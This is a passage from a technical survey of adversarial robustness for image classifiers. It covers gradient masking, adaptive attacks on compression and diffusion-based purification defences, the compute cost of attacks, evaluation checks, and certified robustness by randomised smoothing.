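| 50 | 50 | 67.92% | 69.92% |
| 50 | 10 | 58.76% | 69.92% |
| 50 | 5 | 43.56% | 69.92% |
| 50 | 1 | 7.10% | 69.92% |
| 10 | 1 | 7.02% | 69.94% |
| 1 | 1 | 5.50% | 71.54% |
| 1 | 25 | 68.14% | 71.54% |
| 0 | 25 | 78.94% | 80.64% |

An evaluator who followed the usual advice and took the gradient through the entire defence would report 67.92% accuracy under attack and conclude that the attack had almost no effect. Taking the gradient through a single round requires less computation and reduces the same defence's accuracy to 7.10%.

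The last row has no defence. The classifier is an ordinary one that PGD normally defeats easily, but it keeps 78.94% accuracy because the attacker computed the gradient through 25 rounds of JPEG that the classifier doesn't use. The apparent robustness in the other rows with long gradients must largely have the same cause.

The 49 extra rounds might add 1.6 points of accuracy, from 5.50% to 7.10%. Even that gain is doubtful, because a gradient through one round is exact for a one-round defence but only approximate for a fifty-round defence. A single round of JPEG also protects very little against a longer attack, since accuracy fell to 0.02% when Räber and colleagues ran 400 steps of PGD instead of ten.

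A defence can mask the gradient without repetition, though. Räber and colleagues ran Hyperprior, a neural network that compresses images, once per image before classification. Accuracy was 78.73% without an attack and 78.84% under ten steps of PGD at 4/255 with the true gradient, so the attack didn't reduce accuracy. Perturbations computed on the bare classifier, as if the attacker didn't know about the compression, cut accuracy to 48.76%, and BPDA with the identity as the stand-in for Hyperprior cut it to 10.94%.

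In the most successful attack, Räber and colleagues trained a second network to imitate Hyperprior's output and took the gradient through that network instead, which cut accuracy to 0.98%. This attack ran for 100 steps, whereas 400 steps with the true gradient still left accuracy at 78.92%, so the number of steps can't explain the difference. The true gradient helped the attacker about as much as random numbers used in its place, which left accuracy at 79.22%.

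### Whether realistic reconstructions resist for another reason

Räber and colleagues argue that some of the protection from compression comes from realism rather than masking, where realism means how closely the reconstructed images, as a group, resemble natural ones. Realism differs from fidelity to the original image because a realistic codec invents some of the detail. The researchers suggest that realism helps because the reconstruction has fewer artefacts that might confuse the classifier and because the invented detail covers up what remains of the perturbation.

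Their best evidence comes from CRDR, the codec with an adjustable realism setting. With an ordinary classifier and 400 steps of PGD at 4/255, accuracy was 7.68% at the low setting and 19.22% at the high one. Part of this difference arises because the high setting also gives better accuracy on unaltered images (62.02% against 46.14%). But the high setting still has a relative advantage, since the classifier keeps about 31% of its normal accuracy there and only 17% at the low setting.

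They give several reasons to think that masking doesn't explain it. Against CRDR at the high-realism setting, the true gradient worked better at 4/255 than either stand-in, whereas against Hyperprior it was the worst choice. They also plotted how the loss changes around an attacked image. A rough surface makes it hard for gradients to guide a search. The surface was about equally rough at both settings, with standard deviations of 0.3343 for low realism and 0.3156 for high, so more realism doesn't seem to mean more masking.

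However, both surfaces are about six times rougher than that of the classifier alone (0.0544), and Räber and colleagues accept that some masking remains. At 16/255, attacking with the learned stand-in cut accuracy to 7.98%, compared with 13.93% for the true gradient. When they applied CRDR several times in a row, the best attack again computed its gradient through fewer rounds than the defence used. They also slightly improved their attack on the high setting by computing the gradient at a lower setting.

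Realism probably makes these attacks harder, and comparing settings within a single codec is a good way to show it. It is less certain that realism makes adversarial examples rarer. If both settings partly hide the gradient, the attack may miss more examples in one than in the other, even if the two look equally rough on a plot. Räber and colleagues also ran each experiment with only one random seed. And 19.22% is low, since the eleven robust classifiers they tested kept at least 58% at the same budget without any compression, although against only ten steps of PGD.

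### Masking that a network learns

Networks can learn to mask their gradients even when no feature of their design would explain it, so CRDR could do this even though it is deterministic and has a derivative everywhere the attacker needs one. Gomes trained a network against single-step attacks with a budget of 16/255. Its accuracy was 77.0% against a single-step attack at 8/255, higher than its 71.0% on unaltered images, but zero against PGD. Close to each image, the loss rose steeply in the gradient's direction and then fell again, so a single large step overshot the adversarial examples.

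Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, produced much stronger masking. They put a small image-cleaning network in front of an already trained classifier and trained only the added network, with a small learning rate, for at most one pass through the data. The combined model has no rounding, randomness or long loop, and it includes a shortcut connection, which designers normally add to help gradients flow. Fifty steps of PGD with five restarts lowered its accuracy by only a few points, but a form of BPDA succeeded nearly every time.

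They then built three such models, starting from adversarially trained classifiers, and had the system pick one at random for each query. On CIFAR-10 the combination kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, far above any figure on the leaderboard, but 18.2% under an attack designed for it. A defence can therefore lack all three of the usual causes and still look more robust under a standard white-box attack than it is. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) points out that checklists of warning signs aren't conclusive either.

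### An overstated defence and an overstated attack

Even specialists can find it hard to tell resistance from masking, as a more recent dispute shows. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed a classifier that takes as input several copies of an image at once, at resolutions from 32 pixels across down to 4, each with added noise and small random shifts. They had noticed that when an attack makes a network classify a dog as a car, its intermediate layers still mostly respond as if to a dog. So they trained a small classifier on each of many layers and combined the predictions.

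Their rule for combining them, CrossMax, is based on auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. It first adjusts the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate. Then, for each class, it ignores the highest scores and uses a lower one (the third-highest in the released code), so an attacker gains nothing by fooling one layer very thoroughly.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that their defence, without adversarial training, reached about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. The first figure was close to that of the best adversarially trained network, and the second was about five points higher. The defence takes little compute because it needs only one pass through a network, but it relies on the same noisy copies and combined predictions as many defences that use more. If the figures had held up, they would have been strong evidence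 that a defender can do without adversarial training.

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) re-examined the defence in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*. The larger models weren't public, so they trained their own with the released code and tested them on 100 images from each dataset. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. They found that both the noise and CrossMax were masking the gradient. CrossMax passes on only one layer's score for each class, and the selected layer keeps changing as the attacker alters the image, so a gradient is soon out of date.

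They therefore attacked an easier version of the model, which took a plain average of the layers' scores, and tested the resulting adversarial images on the real one. This applies BPDA's idea of a stand-in to the whole model. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 54.0% under 500 steps of ordinary PGD but 32.6% under this transfer attack. Adding EOT lowered it to 27.5%. They then used the resulting images as starting points for many further attacks on the full defence. In the first version of their study, this reduced accuracy to 4% on CIFAR-10 and less than 1% on CIFAR-100.

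Those last figures were wrong. Fort tried to reproduce them and found that the attack had changed images by more than its own limit of 8/255, as he describes in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025). Each round stayed within 8/255 of its starting image, but from the second round on, that starting image was the previous round's output instead of the original photograph. A colour value of 120 could therefore reach 128 in the first round, 136 in the second and 200 in the tenth. One image was 83/255 away from its original, over ten times the limit, and twenty rounds could in principle reach 160/255. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake within days.

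With the bug corrected, their attack reduces the defence's accuracy to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100, each measured on 100 images with a sampling error of about three points. So the defence has some robustness on CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-10 it does about as well as a program that gives every image the same label, which would be right 10% of the time under any attack.

Fort replies that the released code builds only a demonstration model. He attacked a stronger version within the budget and reports a preliminary figure of over 20% on CIFAR-100. Even this upper bound, from a designer testing his own defence, is less than half of the original 48%. He also argues that some successful attacks change what an image shows. At a lecture, he displayed perturbed images of a house and a sea, which the model had labelled a road and a mountain, and most of the audience agreed with those labels. Bartoldson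 and colleagues found similar cases on CIFAR-10, which supports his point about the benchmark. But two images and a short list of possible answers can't show how many of the successful attacks are of this kind.

The correction changed the size of the result but not its direction. It also shows that attackers' claims need checking as much as defenders' do, because an attack lowers the upper bound on robust accuracy only if it stays within the perturbation budget. An attack is much easier to check than a claim of robustness. The attacker can share the finished images, and anyone can measure how far each one is from its original and run the defended model on it.

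## Why a larger attack budget does not settle the question

The perturbation budget limits how much an attacker may change an image, but nothing limits how long the attacker may spend choosing the change. When a defence survives an attack, the obvious next test is to give the attack more computation. This soon takes more computation than most evaluators have if the defence itself computes a lot. The test can also fail because extra computation doesn't help an attack that optimises the wrong objective.

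### What an attack costs

For a gradient attack on one image,

$$\text{cost} = \text{restarts} \times \text{steps} \times \text{samples} \times \text{cost of one gradient through the defence}.$$

Restarts are the random starting points the attacker tries. Samples are the runs of a randomised defence that the attacker averages over at each step when using EOT. If we measure compute in gradient evaluations of the undefended static model, we can compare attacks on very different defences.

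A thorough attack on a static network might use five restarts of 100 steps, which requires 5 × 100 = 500 static-model gradients per image. Croce and colleagues lowered the robust accuracy of adaptive denoising from 69.71% to 33.7%. Their attack on this purifier took ten steps and averaged 200 samples at each step, and the defence took 176 times as long to run as the static model. Assuming a single start, each image required the equivalent of about 10 × 200 × 176 = 352,000 static-model gradients, 704 times as many as the attack on the static network.

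If computing one gradient through the static network took a millisecond (an invented figure), attacking 1,000 images would take about eight minutes on the static network and four days on the purifier. The four-day attack is short, with only ten steps per image. Five restarts of 100 steps, with the same averaging, would take nearly seven months.

This arithmetic is rough because the factor of 176 comes from running times measured for classification, not for gradients, and it depends on the hardware and the code. Closed-loop control, for example, makes only nine passes through its network per prediction, but it took 59 times as long as its static model in the same study. Croce and colleagues also left one part of the purifier out of their gradient, which somewhat reduced the compute each gradient needed. Even if the ratio of 704 is three times too high, the attack on the purifier still used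 more than 200 times as much compute.

The slowdown also affects the defender, on every input. The attack computed 2,000 gradients through the purifier and 500 through the static network. The attack's compute therefore rose fourfold relative to the defender's, because the defence's randomness required averaging.

### When evaluators run out of computation

Suppose an evaluator has enough compute per image for 10,000 gradients through a static network. That is enough for an attack on the static network with five restarts of 2,000 steps each. Against a purifier that is 176 times slower, the same compute is enough for only 56 gradients. The evaluator can take 56 steps that each follow a single noisy run, or five steps that each average eleven runs. Both attacks are weak, so the purifier may look robust even if it isn't.

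Specialists have had this problem as well. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked thirteen published defences and found all of them less robust than claimed. One was Mixup Inference, which blends the input with fifteen other images in turn and averages the network's outputs. Its designers had reported about 57% robust accuracy under their own adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the network without the defence. They thought more steps or restarts would probably lower it further, but stopped because the defence was slow to run. More computation might have closed the remaining gap of 1.4 points.

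ME-Net, another of the thirteen, deletes random pixels and rebuilds the image. Its slowest version needs about a second of processor time per image, so Tramèr and colleagues tested that version only with the attack they had already developed for a faster one. They didn't test its adversarially trained form because training it would have taken on the order of ten processor-years.

Attackers can also use a limited compute budget more efficiently. In *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, Hou, Gao and Liu (2025) estimate that 20 to 100 PGD steps take about as much computation as 40 to 200 ordinary classifications, since each step runs the network forwards and backwards. The usual way to save computation is to take fewer steps. They found that a network's activations soon become very similar from one step to the next, so their attack recomputes part of a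 layer's output only where its input has changed enough, and reuses the rest. They report stronger attacks than existing methods with the same amount of computation. A purifier that adds fresh noise on every run would probably allow less reuse, because the activations would keep changing even when the image hardly did.

### Computation spent in the wrong place

The attacks on closed-loop control, a defence that adds corrections to the network's activations, show how much it matters which network an attack targets. The designers had attacked the undefended network and then shown the resulting images to the defended one. They argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible because the attacker would have to push the corrections towards zero and differentiate through the whole optimisation that produces them. Croce and colleagues repeated the designers' test with 20 steps of PGD and measured 34.5%.

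An attacker can avoid both obstacles, because the defence may still give a wrong answer when its corrections are not zero, and an approximate gradient is often good enough. Croce and colleagues let the defence compute its corrections, treated them as constants, and took the gradient through the final pass only. With the same 20 steps, this attack reduced robust accuracy to 9.5%. Using 100 steps of AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, reduced it to 5.6%.

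Aiming the attack at the defence therefore lowered the score by 25 points, and a longer run with a better optimiser lowered it by another four. The redirected attack needed more computation per step because it had to run the defence each time. But extra computation would have helped the original attack little, since it had already fooled the undefended network on every image.

Random restarts can't replace averaging gradients. The ME-Net evaluation used many restarts, but each search followed gradients from single noisy runs. Against one version of ME-Net, Tramèr and colleagues measured 35% accuracy with 200 single-run steps and 15% when they averaged gradients from 40 runs at each step. The Mixup Inference evaluation had a related flaw because it averaged the finished perturbations from several failed attacks instead of the gradients at each step.

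Sometimes the useful attack takes a lot of compute. The k-Winners-Take-All defence keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so the loss jumps whenever the set of winners changes. Tramèr and colleagues ran 400 steps of PGD, ten times as many as the designers had, and found adversarial examples only by what looked like chance. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 noisy copies of the image at each of 100 steps. Accuracy fell to zero for the normally trained network and to 0.16% for an adversarially trained one, for which the designers had reported 50.0%. This attack took two million gradients per image, while the defence needs only one pass.

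An attacker can also maximise the wrong quantity. One defence in the same study compares the network's scores for an image with its scores for up to thousands of noisy copies, and rejects the image if the scores differ too much. Its designers reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks. PGD makes the network as confident as possible in a wrong label, and this unusual confidence helps the defence detect the attack. More PGD steps would only make the image easier to detect.

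Tramèr and colleagues instead chose a natural image from another class and altered the input until the network gave the two images similar scores. This always fooled the classifier. The defence detected 17% of these attacks with one source of noise and 10% with ten, so the version that used more compute did worse. After they added EOT to the attack, the defence detected none.

### An expensive attack that returned unaltered images

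Contrastive purification was tested by attacking the static network and passing the resulting images to the defended one. AutoAttack left the defended network with 67.79% accuracy. Surprisingly, a single 200-step attack was more effective despite being a much smaller effort, leaving 63.83%.

Croce and colleagues traced the difference to a default setting. AutoAttack returns the original image when its attack fails or when the network already misclassifies the image. The static network resisted attack on about 59% of the images, so the defended network received at least that share unperturbed. AutoAttack also doesn't try to increase the model's confidence in the wrong label after changing the prediction, so even its successful images may be close to the decision boundary, where a purifier can easily move them back across it.

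A failed perturbation is still worth keeping because it has usually moved the image closer to the decision boundary, and a defence that alters the image again may then push it across. The same default setting affected tests of two other defences. The two middle columns of this table show the defended model's accuracy on images that Croce and colleagues computed on the static model.

| Defence | Static model alone | AutoAttack, default setting | AutoPGD, failed perturbations kept | Lowest accuracy found |
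|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | 53.9% | 60.9% | 52.2% | 52.2% |
| Contrastive purification | 59.4% | 67.0% | 63.9% | 58.4% |
| Hedge Defense | 63.0% | 69.2% | 65.9% | 61.0% |

Under the default setting, all three defences seem to gain between six and eight points over the static model. SODEF's gain disappears when the attacker keeps the failed perturbations. The other two still appear to gain three to five points until the attacker targets the defence itself. An evaluator who ran AutoAttack's default version ten times as long would still have passed on clean images in place of the failed perturbations.

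### What a flat curve shows

Evaluators often plot accuracy against the number of attack steps. If the curve is still falling at the end, the attack was too short and the reported accuracy is too high. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps to see whether more attacks succeed. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with a perturbation limit of 8/255, they expect a good white-box attack to level off within 100 to 1,000 steps, though they mention one case that needed a million steps.

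If accuracy stops falling as an attack is given more steps, this shows only that this attack, with its particular loss, gradient and step size, has stopped making progress. When Räber and colleagues attacked the Hyperprior codec, 400 steps along the true gradient did not lower accuracy, but a shorter attack through a learned substitute broke the defence. Extending the first attack to 4,000 steps would probably have made the defence look better tested without making the robustness estimate more accurate.

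### Checks and their blind spots

Researchers therefore look for signs that an attack is failing because it is flawed rather than because the model is robust. If the perturbation has no limit, a working attack must reduce accuracy to zero, because the attacker can replace the entire photograph. A black-box attack should not succeed more often than a white-box one, since an attacker with full access can do everything a black-box attacker can. Carlini and colleagues recommend both checks but call their list "neither necessary nor sufficient".

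Gomes applied these checks to many CIFAR-10 networks. The table gives the accuracy of four of them under attack. The first had ordinary adversarial training, and the other three mask their gradients.

| Network | PGD | Black-box attack | PGD, no limit on ε | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 29.5% | 39.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Gradient clipping | 11.5% | 41.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
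| Feature Scatter | 67.5% | 67.0% | 0.0% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 73.5% | 73.0% | 4.0% | 39.0% |

The unlimited attack exposes only Adversarial Interpolation. Gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update during training, passes both checks but has no robust accuracy. Feature Scatter's accuracy also falls to zero under the unlimited attack, and its half-point difference between PGD and the black-box attack is too small to mean much. How quickly accuracy falls as the budget grows can be more informative than whether it reaches zero. Doubling the budget to 16/255 lowered PGD accuracy from 29.5% to 8.0% for the adversarially trained network, but only from 67.5% to 61.5% for Feature Scatter.

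Black-box checks are least reliable for the defences that need them most. Carlini and colleagues warn that randomised models defeat most attacks that work without gradients, and that such attacks may need more than 100,000 queries. Even 10,000 queries per image to adaptive denoising would take as much computation as 1.76 million static classifications. Defences can also easily survive a black-box attack that is badly run. The designers of the anti-adversary defence reported 86.0% accuracy under such an attack for both the static and the defended model, close to the 88.0% accuracy on clean images. Croce and colleagues reduced both models' accuracy to 66.6% with a more efficient attack.

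Testing a defence with perturbations made for the static model takes little compute and reveals defences that change little. But a purifier can disrupt these perturbations and still have adversarial examples of its own, as contrastive purification did. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can't disprove a claim of robust accuracy below about 50%.

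An evaluator can make a randomised defence deterministic by fixing its random seed. If the attack still fails, the noise isn't the explanation and the attack probably has another fault. Croce and colleagues measured 56.4% for contrastive purification with a fixed seed and 58.4% with fresh randomness, which suggests that randomness contributed little. However, fixing the seed can't reveal a bad gradient in a non-random part of the defence.

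None of these checks replaces an adaptive attack. Athalye and colleagues require the attacker to design it after the defence is final, and to design another if the defence changes. Yet Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences even though nearly all the original evaluations had included adaptive attacks. Many of those evaluations reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. One warning sign of a weak adaptive attack is that it does no better than an attack that ignores the defence, as happened with Mixup Inference, contrastive purification and AID-Purifier.

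### Planting adversarial examples

All these checks detect signs of a weak attack. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) test the attack directly by hiding adversarial examples and checking whether it finds them. Laboratories do the same with positive controls, which are samples that should test positive.

1. Take a test image and keep the whole defended network except its last layer.
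2. Make some altered copies of the image well inside the perturbation budget and others exactly at its edge.
3. Train a new last layer to give one answer for the original and the inner copies, and another for the edge copies. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the evaluator's attack on the new network. Each edge copy is now an adversarial example, so a good attack should find one.
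5. Try a similar number of random changes, to make sure that the planted examples aren't too easy to find.

The researchers required an attack to find a planted adversarial example on at least 95% of images. The original evaluations of eleven out of thirteen published defences fell short. One attack succeeded only 4% of the time, which led the researchers to a bug that let the network's internal statistics change during the attack. After they fixed the bug and increased the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack passed the test perfectly and lowered the defence's robust accuracy from the reported 60.15% to 1% or less.

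The two evaluations that wrongly passed show the limits of the method. In one, the designers had set the attack to move away from the network's predicted label instead of the true one, so on some misclassified images it corrected the network's mistake. The test can't detect this error, because its new network always classifies the original image correctly. In the other, of Feature Scatter, random changes alone found a planted example more than 75% of the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the test harder.

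A low score also doesn't make an attack useless, since four improved attacks broke their defences but failed the test. One was the attack on Mixup Inference that Tramèr and colleagues had stopped early to save computation, so the test can apparently detect when an effective attack is unfinished.

The method may be harder to apply to a strong purifier. If the purifier turns the inner copies and the edge copies into nearly the same picture, the new last layer can't separate them, and the evaluator has to skip the image. The evaluator would then need a different way to plant examples. Zimmermann and colleagues expect designers of unusual defences to develop their own versions of the test.

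### What a claim of robustness should report

Anyone who claims that more computation makes a model robust should first report the static model's score under an equally careful attack. They should also report accuracy on clean images and the time per classification, since Croce and colleagues ask designers to weigh any gain against its drawbacks.

The robust accuracy itself should be the worst case for each image over several different attacks:

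$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\min_{a}\,\mathrm{correct}(a,x),$$

where $\mathrm{correct}(a,x)$ is 1 if the model still classifies image $x$ correctly after attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. Suppose one attack breaks images 1 to 40 out of 100 and another breaks images 31 to 70. Each leaves 60% accuracy, but together they leave 30%.

Tramèr and colleagues found that a few thousand random perturbations could push one randomised defence below 50% accuracy on handwritten digits, largely because the model's scores varied from run to run. Counting every chance failure would make such a defence look worse than it is. The evaluator should instead pick the most promising perturbation for each image, rerun the defence on it with fresh randomness, and report the average.

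The most useful figure would plot accuracy against attack cost, measured in static-model gradients, with one curve for each level of test-time compute. The evaluator would have to retune the attack at each level and, where possible, check its settings with planted examples. If the added compute only slows the attacker down, its curve will be the static model's shifted to the right, leveling off at the same accuracy. If the compute adds robustness, the curve will level off higher.

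Designers should also release their code, trained models and perturbed images. According to Carlini and colleagues, the team that re-examined the 2018 defences spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. In 2019, about one paper re-evaluated old defences for every ten that proposed new ones.

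## Defences that add noise: guarantees from sampling and cleaning by diffusion models

The robust accuracies discussed so far are upper bounds, because a better attack could lower any of them. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem. The defender classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote, and a theorem then gives a distance within which no perturbation can change the result. Calculating this distance doesn't require running an attack, so gradient masking can't inflate it.

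Diffusion purification also adds noise to the input, but then removes it with an image generator. Its designers tested it with attacks instead of proving a guarantee, and its measured robustness has fallen as the attacks improved.

### A vote among noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier $f$, which they call the base classifier. They define a smoothed classifier $g$ that returns the label $f$ is most likely to give when random noise changes the input:

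$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+z)=c\big), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The noise is Gaussian, and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. Suppose $f$ gives its most common label to a noisy copy with probability at least $p$, where $p$ is more than one half. Then $g$ returns the same label for every input within a distance

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

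of $x$. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)=0$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.8)=0.84$. The distance is the $\ell_2$ norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values.

The proof considers the cloud of noisy copies around $x$. An attacker who adds a perturbation $\delta$ moves the centre of the cloud, but the old and new clouds overlap. The worst base classifier for the defender is one with a flat decision boundary at right angles to $\delta$. In that case, the probability of the original label falls from $p$ to

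$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2$ is less than $R$. With $p = 0.8$, the attacker has to move the cloud by at least 0.84σ to overturn the vote. The theorem assumes nothing about how $f$ works inside, and it also holds if $f$ is itself random. Cohen and colleagues prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from $p$ alone.

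No one can compute the exact probability for a neural network, so the defender estimates it by sampling:

1. Classify a small number of noisy copies, 100 in the experiments, and note the most common label.
2. Classify $N$ fresh copies and count how many get that label.
3. Calculate $p$ from the count as a lower confidence bound on the true probability. Cohen and colleagues accept a 0.1% chance that the bound is too high.
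4. If $p$ is above one half, return the label and the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

### What more copies can prove

If all $N$ copies get the same label, the confidence bound is $p = 0.001^{1/N}$. The table compares the certified radius in that case with the radius when 80% of the copies get the label.

| Noisy copies, N | All copies agree | 80% of copies agree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.39σ |
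| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 0.70σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 0.80σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 0.83σ |
| No limit | No limit | 0.84σ |

Even if every noisy copy gets the same label, the certified radius grows very slowly with the number of copies. Certifying 4σ takes about 220,000 copies, and 5σ takes about 24 million. If the true probability of the top class is 0.8, the radius never exceeds 0.84σ, however many copies the defender classifies.

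Sampling more noisy copies doesn't change the smoothed classifier. Its true radius depends on the noise level and on how often the base classifier gets noisy copies right, and a larger sample only lets the defender prove more of that radius. Voting turns the base classifier's stability under random noise into resistance to perturbations chosen by an attacker, but voting over more copies doesn't increase that stability.

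An ordinary network has little of this stability because it isn't trained on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on them. Raising σ increases the radius for a given $p$, but it hides more of the image and lowers $p$. Their ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25 had 67% accuracy without a perturbation and 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1.0, accuracy without a perturbation fell to 44%, but the classifier had 12% certified accuracy at a radius of 3.0.

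These radii are $\ell_2$ distances, so they cannot be compared directly with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, which lets an attacker change every value by that much at once. On an ImageNet picture with about 150,000 values, changing each by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ distance of about 12.2. A certified radius of 0.5 only covers changing every value by about a third of a colour step (1/255). On a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, the full 8/255 change has an $\ell_2$ distance of 1.74, and the same radius covers about 2.3 steps per value. The guarantee is real, but it is much weaker than the protection most of the attack-based tests are meant to measure.

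Certification is also slow. Classifying 100,000 copies of one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on the graphics card Cohen and colleagues used. A defender who needs only the label can use fewer copies, and a prediction with 100 took 0.15 seconds. The procedure abstains when the vote is too close, which happened on 12% of pictures with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can therefore deny the defender an answer by bringing the vote close to a tie, even if $g$ itself would still be right.

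### Removing the noise before the vote

The defender can improve the base classifier by removing noise from each copy before classifying it. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, did this with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to predict what a noisy picture looked like without the noise. They added Gaussian noise to the input, ran the diffusion model once to remove it, and classified the result. They repeated this many times with fresh noise to collect the votes, then used Cohen and colleagues' theorem to calculate the radius from them.

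They used publicly available models for both parts on ImageNet and retrained neither. The table compares their results with those of Cohen and colleagues.

| Certified $\ell_2$ radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Carlini and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 71.1% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 54.3% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 29.5% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 13.1% |

Certified accuracy was 14 points above the best earlier result at a radius of 0.5, but about seven points below the best methods of the time at a radius of 3.0. Carlini and colleagues suggest that when the noise is very strong, the diffusion model generates details that belong to another class.

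This is the best support so far for the claim that test-time compute can replace robust training, because neither network had adversarial training and the result doesn't depend on an attack. But the improvement over 2019 came from better trained networks, with 552 million weights in the diffusion model and 305 million in the classifier, rather than from more votes. Carlini and colleagues certified ImageNet pictures with 10,000 copies of each, a tenth as many as Cohen and colleagues used.

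The denoiser's training affects how accurate the classifier is. In a CIFAR-10 experiment with noise of σ = 0.5, the classifier identified 60.1% of pictures when the denoiser was trained only at that noise level, and 72.3% when the denoiser was a standard diffusion model, trained on a wide range of noise levels. Briefly retraining the classifier on denoised pictures also helped, raising certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 55.7% to 63.8% for a network trained only on CIFAR-10.

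Carlini and colleagues also tested removing the noise gradually, as a diffusion model does when generating a picture. The usual method adds a little fresh noise after each step, and classifiers were less accurate on the resulting pictures than on those denoised in a single step. A more advanced method, which adds no fresh noise and runs the diffusion model 35 times per copy, raised accuracy at σ = 0.5 from 64.0% to 73.0% with the smaller classifier and from 71.6% to 73.1% with the larger one. So extra computation can make the base classifier more stable under noise, especially if it is weak. However, these accuracies were measured on randomly noisy pictures, and the team did not report the resulting certified radii.

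We can't rank these defences against adversarially trained networks directly. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, the best certified accuracy in the 2022 study was 65.5%, while static networks have kept up to 82.32% accuracy under AutoAttack. The first figure is a lower bound on robust accuracy and the second is an upper bound, so the true values could be closer together or in the opposite order.

### Cleaning with a diffusion model

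Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used diffusion models differently. Their defence, DiffPure, cleans the input once and makes no use of the smoothing theorem. It works in two stages. It first mixes the possibly altered picture $x_a$ with Gaussian noise $z$:

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,z.$$

The time $t^*$ sets the amount of noise, and $\alpha$ falls as $t^*$ rises. The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure usually adds noise up to time step 100 of the model's 1,000, then removes it in 100 steps.

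The added noise is meant to swamp the small perturbation, so that the diffusion model can rebuild a natural picture from what remains. Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of natural and altered pictures become more alike as noise is added to both. This explains why purification might work, but it doesn't guarantee the right label for any particular picture. The noise must be strong enough to remove the perturbation without destroying the object. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) argue in *ADBM* that, at noise levels that preserve the object, the two distributions often still differ noticeably.

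DiffPure had a reported robust accuracy of 71.29% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, without retraining the classifier. Its claimed advantage over adversarially trained networks was up to 5.44 points under AutoAttack, and up to 36 points against kinds of perturbation that those networks had not been trained on.

They did try to attack the complete defence, but calculating a gradient in the usual way requires storing the results of every denoising step, which takes too much memory. They instead used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backwards through the process and needs the same amount of memory however many steps there are. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on how accurately a numerical solver handles both equations.

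### DiffPure under better attacks

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the adjoint method with a surrogate process, a shorter version of the purifier. It removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so the whole calculation fits in memory. The attacker takes the gradient through the shorter version and tests the resulting picture on the full defence.

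They combined this with 200 steps of PGD, averaging 20 noisy runs at each step. The table shows how much accuracy fell on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 when they took gradients directly through a defence or its surrogate.

| Defence | Earlier way of obtaining the gradient | Accuracy with earlier gradient | Accuracy with direct or surrogate gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Adjoint method | 74.38% | 46.84% |
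| GDMP | BPDA | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| DISCO | BPDA | 47.18% | 0.00% |

The same approach lowered the adaptive denoising purifier's robust accuracy from 66.91% to 33.48%, almost exactly the figure Croce and colleagues had found with their own attack. An adversarially trained network with the same architecture as the classifier used with DiffPure had 63.38% robust accuracy in a single pass.

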